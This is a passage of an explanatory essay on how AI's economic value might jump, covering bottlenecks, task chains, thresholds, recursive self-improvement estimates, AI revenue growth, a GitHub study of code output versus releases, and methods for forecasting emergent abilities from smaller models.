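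Bottlenecks can also make firms adopt AI earlier, and for more tasks at once, than a task-by-task comparison would suggest. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, point out that a worker who gives up one task has more time for the others. Suppose a worker divides the day between two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day it gets, and the value of the product is the two qualities multiplied. Spending half the day on each gives a value of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine can do one task at a quality of only 0.3, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and the product is worth 0.3. The firm should use the machine even though the worker is better at that task. Once the machine's quality passes 0.25, the firm goes from not using it at all to giving it the whole task. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none.

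Whether it makes sense to use AI for one step of a job also depends on the steps next to it. If AI does the first and third steps and a person does the second, somebody has to check the AI's work and hand it over between steps. It may be cheaper to let AI do all three and check once at the end, even when the person would do the second step better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) call such a run of steps a chain. In their model, the return to better AI can shrink for a while before it grows, so one disappointing improvement doesn't necessarily mean the next will disappoint too. Their data fit the model in one respect: AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it.

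When the last bottleneck is removed, the abilities it had kept out of use may all come into use together. AI Impacts considers the example of self-driving cars. By the time a car is safe enough to drive alone everywhere, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly once such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's best skills earlier, as they did with navigation software long before cars could steer themselves. It concedes that this doesn't work for every skill, since a computer's fast reactions are little use while a person is steering.

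AI can cause harm before it can do every part of a job. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also bring its dangers forward. Running a bank requires many things to go right, so a criminal with a model that is superhuman only at software could do great damage by breaking one of them.

### Thresholds that attract a crowd

A small improvement can matter enormously in other technologies as well as AI. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve gradually until one can reach the next island. The economic value of a technology might therefore jump even if technical progress is smooth.

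Crossing a threshold of practical value may not bring a jump in value for money, because people try hardest where the reward is largest. AI Impacts imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. If existing guns manage only 100 metres a second, manufacturers will be willing to make the faster gun even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Buyers then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money hardly jumps, although bullet speed may well have jumped because of the extra effort. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since their leap in explosive power brought no obvious leap in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

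This reply is weaker for AI than for guns. Manufacturers can invest to reach a threshold only if they know where it is, and nobody knows in advance which missing skill is keeping AI from doing, say, legal work. Most of the cost of an AI model is also in developing it. Once several developers have crossed the threshold, competition can push the price down towards the cost of running the model, and buyers then get most of the gain at once. But the reply explains why an obvious and valuable threshold, such as reliable programming, attracts enormous investment well before anyone reaches it.

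An AI that improves from slightly worse than a person to slightly better might go from losing every job to that person to winning them all. Few technologies have overtaken something as widespread and important as human labour, so this would be a reason to expect a jump from AI in particular.

AI Impacts answers that people aren't all at one level, so there is no single point at which AI overtakes them. Even against one person, the machine will be ahead on some tasks and behind on others. In the delegation example, the success rate at which checked AI becomes cheaper varies widely with what the person charges. It is 25% if the person charges $200 instead of $100, and 83% if the person charges $60. Differences in skill also spread out the points at which AI becomes worth using. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who differ in skill at each task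 and decide task by task whether to use the machine.

This is a good reply for the labour market as a whole. It is less convincing when someone must choose one or the other for an entire job, or when the workers have similar skills and pay. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if the human range proved very narrow for some important ability.

### Research that speeds up research

AI can also raise the value of an improvement by helping to make the next one. Suppose each gain in AI leads to r further gains of the same size, because better models help researchers. Those gains lead to r² more, and so on. The total is

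1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the total is 2, so the feedback doubles the original gain. At r = 0.9 the total is 10. At r = 1 or above, the total grows without limit for as long as r stays that high. A steady rise in r therefore adds very little to the total at first and much more as r approaches 1.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, draws a comparison with nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium can move the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. The individual collisions are no different, but a reaction that would have died out now keeps growing.

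The change may not be obvious when r passes 1. If r is 0.95, the first five rounds of gains add up to about 4.5. If r is 1.05, they add up to about 5.5, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. After fifty rounds, the totals are about 18 and 209. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a fuller model, in which AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. More productive researchers can also speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, so a period of rapid progress doesn't prove that r has passed 1.

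In its early analysis, AI Impacts found the feedback argument unconvincing because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate the world. It said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the relationships in the loop pointed to very fast growth.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) presents a model of when AI progress would keep accelerating even with no growth in researchers or computing power. It measures AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Suppose researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient, so that the same ability takes 1% less compute. On past trends, this adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each point adds 15% to research effort, the gain adds about 1% to effort. Algorithmic efficiency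 and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort should yield about 1% more efficiency. This second efficiency gain is as large as the first, so r is 1.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, well below 15%. In the simple series, 9% corresponds to an r of just under 0.6 and a total of about 2.4. The economists think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain. If it was only twofold, r is about 0.3 and the total is about 1.4.

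So the best available estimate puts the loop below the threshold, but the calculation is fragile. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from doing little for engineers to doing a lot. If the fourfold gain was real and one of its two doublings came with the last four points, the recent return was about 19% a point, above the threshold. The answer also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of threefold a year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. With tenfold progress and the same growth in inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of where the loop is now. They call their calibration very rough and expect the return to be rising.

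Even a loop that passes 1 might soon drop below it again. Suppose two processes each take half the compute in training, and AI can help improve only one of them. Total compute can then fall by at most half, however efficient that process becomes. Some improvements also have ceilings. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts. A shortage of compute for experiments could also weaken the loop, because better ideas are of limited use to researchers who can't test them.

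A sudden acceleration in AI research would not necessarily extend to other work. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the skills that help improve AI, and many of those are easy to check and therefore easy to train. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a near-term acceleration in software and mathematics is more likely than one across all fields. AI could still improve slowly at tasks such as running a shop unless the faster research also found a better way for it to learn them, which Forethought expects would happen.

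### Revenue and adoption

Christiano once proposed using AI companies' revenue to test whether AI's effects build up continuously, as he expects. If they do, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. On the opposing view, the explosion could start when they are earning much less. He suggested assuming that, on this view, the start is equally likely to fall in any of the six orders of magnitude between $10 million and $10 trillion. Each time revenue grows tenfold without an explosion, one of the six is ruled out. At $1 billion a year, the odds should have shifted towards gradual change by a factor of 1.5, and at $100 billion by a factor of 3.

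He guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and would reach $10 billion two or three years later, if not sooner. Revenue grew faster than that. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gave OpenAI's annualised revenue as $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) put it above $40 billion. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) cited one unnamed source for a figure above $65 billion at Anthropic. The two August figures together exceed $100 billion, though they are recent sales scaled up to a full year, not revenue earned over a year. By Christiano's test, someone who began with even odds should now give gradual change a probability of about 75%.

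Byrnes rejected the test when Christiano proposed it. He expected a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that did not yet exist, and said this belief implied nothing about the sales of language models, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary software could earn a billion dollars, because translation alone was said to be a $60 billion industry. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect existing kinds of AI to level off before they transform the economy, and asked where they would level off. Byrnes's objection was reasonable when revenue was $1 billion. It gets harder to maintain as revenue approaches the trillions, but $100 billion is only a hundredth of $10 trillion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. At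 that rate, growing from $100 billion to $10 trillion would take a little over four years.

Revenue has grown steeply, but so far without an obvious break. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) reports the nearest thing to one, though it also relies on unnamed sources. If the report is right and measures the same thing as the August figure, OpenAI's revenue rose by up to 75% in about seven weeks. At the growth rate between 2024 and 2025, that rise would have taken five to six months, so it put revenue about four months ahead of the earlier trend.

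Total revenue is still a poor guide to thresholds in particular kinds of work. It combines sales to many customers who face different prices and risks, so a sudden switch to AI in one trade would hardly affect the total. It is better evidence against the idea that AI would earn almost nothing until a final leap.

Adoption figures alone can't show whether firms have crossed a threshold that matters. The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about half a percentage point a month, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). That rise looks gradual, but the question doesn't distinguish between a firm that uses a chatbot for the occasional letter and one that has handed its accounts over to AI. A firm in the delegation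 example would say yes at a success rate of 51% and at 99%, so the survey wouldn't show when it stopped checking the AI's work. Cunningham and colleagues cite another survey, of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks because every stage of its production leaves records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

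| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Commits had increased with each later generation of tools. Autocomplete alone accounted for a 40% rise, and agents that work alongside the developer brought the total to 140%. The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and some may have adopted it just as they were getting busy. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in the two groups' trends beforehand. As a check, they also ran the same test on coding tools without AI.

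They explain the pattern by the human work at each stage. Somebody has to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release, and more code is a poor substitute for that. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort, and values of 1 or more would mean that enough code could make up for any lack of it. The most that unlimited output at one stage can do for the next is to multiply it by

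(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, the limit is 1.26, so even infinite code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. If θ is 0.9, the limit is 2.15. It disappears only if AI can also do the later stage without human review.

The results are what one would expect if AI had greatly improved the early parts of a job and left the final parts to people. None of the tools in the study took over those final parts, so the study didn't test what would happen if AI did them too. Releases might then jump, or some other constraint might hold them back.

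There are already signs that finding users is another constraint. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number has risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new applications in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of the applications found almost no users. Either the extra applications are not very good, or people need longer to discover them. The data do not cover the software that companies write for themselves, where finding users is less of a problem. For consumer software, automating review might mostly add to the number of applications with almost no users.

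## Whether a jump can be forecast from smaller models

A firm that knows the cost of checking AI's work and the cost of a missed error can calculate in advance the success rate at which it should hand a task to AI. To plan for the switch, it also has to know when a model will reach that rate. Until that model exists, most of the evidence comes from smaller ones.

### An argument about GPT-3

In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, pointed to a graph of progress on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Barnett called that a discontinuity, though not a shocking one. Someone who extended the trend in 2018 would have expected a model to reach roughly that score fairly soon.

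Gwern replied that the score was the wrong thing to forecast. He said the line didn't show that a model at 0.95 bits per character would be a toy, one at 0.90 mostly useless and one at 0.80 useful. Nor did it show which ability would appear next, at what size, or how much money a further drop of 0.01 bits would bring in. He suspected that the smooth curve was the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate S-curves, much as in Michaud's theory of discrete skills. He challenged Barnett to find anyone who had written down in 2018 what models of these sizes would be able to do.

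Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. He accepted that smooth trends might underlie every important change, and argued that someone who had watched AI develop on a few other planets could use those trends to predict the changes. Since nobody has, he thought nobody knows where on the trend lines the changes fall. Christiano asked him for a definite prediction. Christiano was willing to forecast revenue, the jobs AI does or any existing benchmark, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a better measure if those were wrong. Another participant asked Yudkowsky to name a jump that Christiano didn't expect, define it precisely and bet on it.

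Neither side had fully made its case. To make his trend useful, Barnett needed to connect it in advance to something people care about. A commenter gave the example of Go ratings. Suppose the best program is 400 points below a champion and gains 200 points a year. By the standard rating formula, it wins 9% of their games now, 24% after a year, 50% after two years and 91% after four. Anyone with the ratings and the formula could predict this steep rise, but nobody has a comparable formula for most work.

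Gwern made a good case that nobody predicted GPT-3's abilities, but an ability can be unpredicted without breaking a trend. To show a break, he would have needed a record of the same ability in earlier models and evidence that a forecast based on it was badly wrong. Barnett accepted that arithmetic might have broken a trend, but he expected such breaks to be harder to find than smooth improvements. As an example of smooth improvement, he cited a Google chatbot whose ratings for sensible and specific replies rose in a straight line as its text prediction improved.

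### Forecasting in two steps

Researchers have tried to forecast a larger model's task score by fitting two curves to results from smaller models. The first, a scaling law, predicts the larger model's loss from its compute. The second, often S-shaped, converts that loss into a task score. The second curve may be very steep, so a small error in the predicted loss can produce a large error in the predicted score.

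Suppose the score on a task is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(40(L − 2)))

where L is the loss in nats. A forecaster who expects a loss of 2.00 predicts a score of 50%. If the loss turns out to be 2.02, only 1% higher, the score is 31%. At a loss of 2.20, the same error would change the score by less than 0.02 percentage points. The forecast is therefore least reliable on the part of the curve where a jump happens.

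The second curve may also be impossible to fit. If every model so far has a loss above 2.2, they all score practically zero on an ordinary test. A curve that starts to rise when loss falls to 2.0 then fits the results as well as one that starts to rise at 1.5 or never rises.

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. At equal loss on C4, the RedPajama models were better at CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At equal loss on computer code, the C4 models were better. A curve relating loss to score therefore holds only for a particular combination of training text, text used to measure the loss, and task.

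### What happened on 46 tasks

Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tasks, and only 18 improved smoothly enough for this kind of forecast. They sorted the tasks by eye, arguing that researchers would disagree about formal criteria too.

| Behaviour | What the score does as the loss falls | Problem for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | improves with little scatter | none within this setup |
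| Inverse | gets worse | lower loss does not mean better performance |
| Nonmonotonic | switches between improving and getting worse | the early trend may reverse |
| Noisy | improves with wide scatter | any one model may be far from the trend |
| Trendless | stays flat, or varies too much to tell | there is no trend to extend |
| Breakthrough | stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | the flat part does not show when the rise will come |

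The same task can also behave differently across experiments. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in one group's results and followed a clean curve in another's. The groups used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. The 39% figure therefore describes these tasks under one set of conditions, and is not the chance that a new task will be predictable.

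### Fitting scores directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters should leave out the loss altogether. These Apple researchers fitted task scores to training compute with

−ln Q = A / C^α

C is compute, and A and α are constants for each task. Q is the score. On multiple-choice tests, it is rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q approaches 1 along an S-curve.

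The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and fitted the direct formula to the models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit. The direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller models well but still gave worse predictions, which the researchers attribute to errors compounding between the steps.

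The advantage may be smaller than that comparison suggests, because the same direct formula has an average relative error of 4.7% in the paper's test-by-test results. Its predictions missed by about two percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Krajewski and colleagues excluded from their fit any run that scored less than five points above guessing, because such scores were too noisy. So they showed that a score is predictable once a model has visibly begun to succeed, but did not test whether anyone could predict when that would happen. This helps reconcile their result with the results on the 46 tasks, since the breakthrough tasks are hard to forecast mainly before their scores start to rise.

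Their formula also assumes that developers keep the same training recipe. When the researchers trained models only on C4, a dataset of general web text, the models did no better than chance at code and mathematics. Models in the same range of compute learned both when the training data included 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. Someone who had tracked only the C4 models would have had no coding trend to extend, and the improvement after the change of data would have looked like a jump.

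In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called NeuNeu, instead of using a formula, to continue the curves of unfinished training runs. It learned from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. NeuNeu predicted the remaining scores of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities the model assigned to individual words.

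Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, while S-curves fitted to the loss were off by 3.56, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks left out of its training. The ranges it predicted were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time.

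An error of two points is less impressive than it sounds because many of these scores hardly vary. On MMLU, a broad exam, guessing the average score from the earlier runs gives an error of 3.9 points, compared with NeuNeu's 2.0. The tasks are also all classification, and none involves a long piece of work. Above all, NeuNeu needs the first fifth of the run it forecasts, so it could help a developer decide whether to continue a run but can't predict the abilities of a model whose training hasn't started.

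### Counting rare successes

A model that fails all of a hundred questions may still have a success rate of up to about 3%. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called PassUntil for measuring lower rates. It samples answers to a question until one or two are right or it has made about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of right answers divided by the number of attempts.

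The researchers then worked out how that rate should grow. The probability of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so −ln P is the sum of the losses on those tokens. If the loss on each token falls towards zero as the same power of model size N, the sum does too:

−ln P = cN^(−α)

This is the Apple formula with model size N in place of compute. It makes forecasting easy because a graph of ln(−ln P) against ln N is a straight line.

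Hu and colleagues used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. Their best forecasts came from fitting a separate curve to each question, because models improve faster on some questions than on others. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the model achieved 5.990%. Their worst forecast of this kind was on naming films from emoji, where they predicted 0.31% and the model got 0.26%. But the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one in the fit, so these results provide little evidence about forecasts for much larger models.

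Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds at a task once in 100,000 attempts, and one with 1 billion succeeds once in 1,000. Then −ln P falls from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. The middle column shows the success rate if −ln P keeps falling by that factor with every tenfold increase in size. The right-hand column shows the success rate if the odds of success instead keep growing a hundredfold with each increase, as they did between the first two models.

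| Parameters (billions) | Success if −ln P keeps falling by 40% | Success if the odds keep growing 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 9% |
| 100 | 8% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 99.9% |

Both curves fit the two measured points exactly. One predicts a gradual rise over several generations of models, and the other predicts a jump from 9% to 91% in a single tenfold step. The rare successes show that something is growing, but two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

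Testing a model of intermediate size would barely help distinguish the two curves. At 0.32 billion parameters, they predict success rates of 1.3 and 1.0 in 10,000. In 400,000 attempts, a tester would expect about 54 successes on one curve and 40 on the other, and chance alone could produce much of that difference. Testing a model with 10 billion parameters would distinguish the curves in a few hundred attempts, but would give only one step of warning before the possible jump.

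The first measurement is also very uncertain. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a tester who makes 100,000 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. If the tester sees exactly one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 100,000. Even if the formula in the middle column is right, the forecast for 100 billion parameters could then range from 3% to 24%.

Statistical methods can reduce the number of attempts a forecast needs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fitting a distribution to a model's success rates on different problems, then using it to estimate how many problems the model would solve in a very large number of attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how the risk of a rare output grows as more people use a model. Both methods predict how one model will behave when it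 is used more, so forecasting a larger model still requires choosing a curve to extrapolate from smaller ones.

Counting successes also requires an automatic way to recognise them and a task that blind guessing almost never solves. On a four-option exam, guessing alone scores about 25%, which hides any small improvement. Making a hundred thousand attempts may be affordable when the task is writing a short program, but not when it is running a shop.

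### When the early curve belongs to another method

Hu and colleagues also used PassUntil to test eight tasks in which a model has to pick up a deliberately unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula predicted, by a widening margin. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes even in 100,000 attempts, so the researchers could not fit the whole curve.

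Long chains of steps don't explain the acceleration. If each step of a task follows the formula but the steps improve at different speeds, the easy ones soon stop mattering and the slowest one limits the success rate. The success rate then grows more slowly than its early trend suggests, so an extrapolation from small models would be too high, whereas an unexpected jump occurs when the extrapolation is too low.

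The researchers suggest that a network may contain more than one circuit that can do the task. Suppose a crude circuit has −ln P = 7N^(−0.1), a better one has −ln P = 20N^(−0.5), and the model's success rate is that of whichever circuit succeeds more often. The crude circuit does so at both N = 1 and N = 10, where it succeeds 0.09% and 0.4% of the time. Extending its curve to N = 100 gives 1.2%, but at that size the better circuit succeeds more often, so the model succeeds 13.5% of the time.

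Both circuits improve smoothly, but the measured results come from the crude one until the better one takes over. More attempts would only have given a more precise measurement of the crude circuit. Hu and colleagues admit that their support for this explanation is superficial. They fitted the curves after seeing the results, and each task had only 20 questions. Still, a carefully measured early trend could plausibly mislead in this way.

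### Other places to look for early signs

Giving partial credit takes much less compute than massive sampling. A tester can do it by recording the probability a model gives to the correct answer, even when the model would have chosen another. But partial credit doesn't always remove the jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that on MMLU and CommonsenseQA the probability of the correct answer also stayed flat and then rose.

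Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use more of the solution. They run a model through an expert's worked answer and record how highly the model ranked each token. Some of their measures give extra weight to rare words or to places where the model's predictions are uncertain. They report that such scores predicted accuracy across an 18-fold range of training compute with about half the error of other methods.

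The scores also put 18 models in nearly the right order on six difficult tests. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. But the model is always given the expert's correct steps up to that point, so a model that matches the expert's solution at almost every token could still fail a long task by drifting off course after its first error. The method also requires a solution written by a person or a stronger model.

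Snell and colleagues looked for early signs of a jump by fine-tuning weak models on examples of a task. A fine-tuned model's score began to rise at a higher loss than it would have without fine-tuning, so a weaker model could already do the task a little. With more examples, the rise began at an even higher loss. By fine-tuning models on different amounts of data, they could fit a curve to the losses at which scores began to rise, then extend it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when models would improve without fine-tuning.

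They tested this on four tasks, using checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would start to improve. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true starting point, and several were much closer. A margin of 0.1 nats is not very strict, since in another of their forecasts a gap of 0.15 nats corresponded to growing a model from 70 to about 325 billion parameters.

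| Task | How far ahead the method worked (multiple of training compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 |

If compute grows fourfold a year, these leads amount to about six months to a year. Snell and colleagues contrast them with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on tasks that smaller models could already partly do. The forecast of 325 billion parameters was for APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, and the researchers had no larger model of the same kind to check it against. They also expect fine-tuning to reveal less about work that combines many skills, such as acting as an agent.

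Some abrupt changes may be predictable from earlier measurements inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint, claims to predict when induction heads will form in individual training runs by monitoring an internal precursor. To measure false alarms, the study included runs in which the data or the network's design prevented the heads from forming. It also reports a successful blind test under rules fixed in advance, which is a stricter test than fitting a curve to a jump that has already happened. But induction heads are among the best-understood circuits in language models, and nobody knows what precursor to look for in the case of a skill such as negotiating.

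### Jumps that smaller models may not reveal

Whether smaller models give any warning depends on what causes the jump.

| Cause of the jump | Possible sign in smaller models | What the sign leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of a long task must succeed | rare complete successes, or more steps completed | how fast errors will keep falling |
| One skill is missing | attempts that keep failing at the same step | when a model will learn the skill |
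| A circuit forms abruptly | sometimes a precursor inside the network | which precursor to watch |
| The random seed matters | different results from repeated runs | which result a single large run will get |
| Developers change the training objective | perhaps rare successes before the change | whether and when they will change it |
| A model gets a new tool | perhaps skill with similar tools | which tool, and how much it will help |
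| Reliability crosses a market threshold | a steadily rising success rate | the buyer's costs |

A curve fitted to base models predicts only the effect of more pretraining. An excellent forecast from smaller base models would have predicted roughly the AIME score of DeepSeek's base model, but not the fivefold increase from outcome training. A forecaster who knew that DeepSeek planned this training could have counted rare successes to judge whether it was likely to work, but could not have learned of the plan from the results of earlier models.

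Testing a new objective on small models first, though an obvious precaution, can give the wrong answer. DeepSeek's early attempts with small models failed, but the method later succeeded with other models of similar size. A developer who stopped after the early failures would have concluded that the method didn't work.

Even 100,000 failures may not help predict how a model will do with a new tool. A model might fail every time it tries to multiply two twenty-digit numbers. With a calculator, it only has to copy the numbers and read the result, which it may have been able to do for years. Its skill at copying is the useful early sign, but a forecaster would look for that only after thinking of the calculator. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a different harness, and its results with the standard harness did not reveal that potential gain.

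Market thresholds are easier to forecast, although no test score jumps when a model crosses one. In the delegation example, anyone who knows the buyer's costs can predict each switch from the trend in the failure rate. Outside forecasters rarely know those costs, and they can get the success rate from a trend such as METR's time horizon only if the buyer's tasks resemble the ones METR tests.
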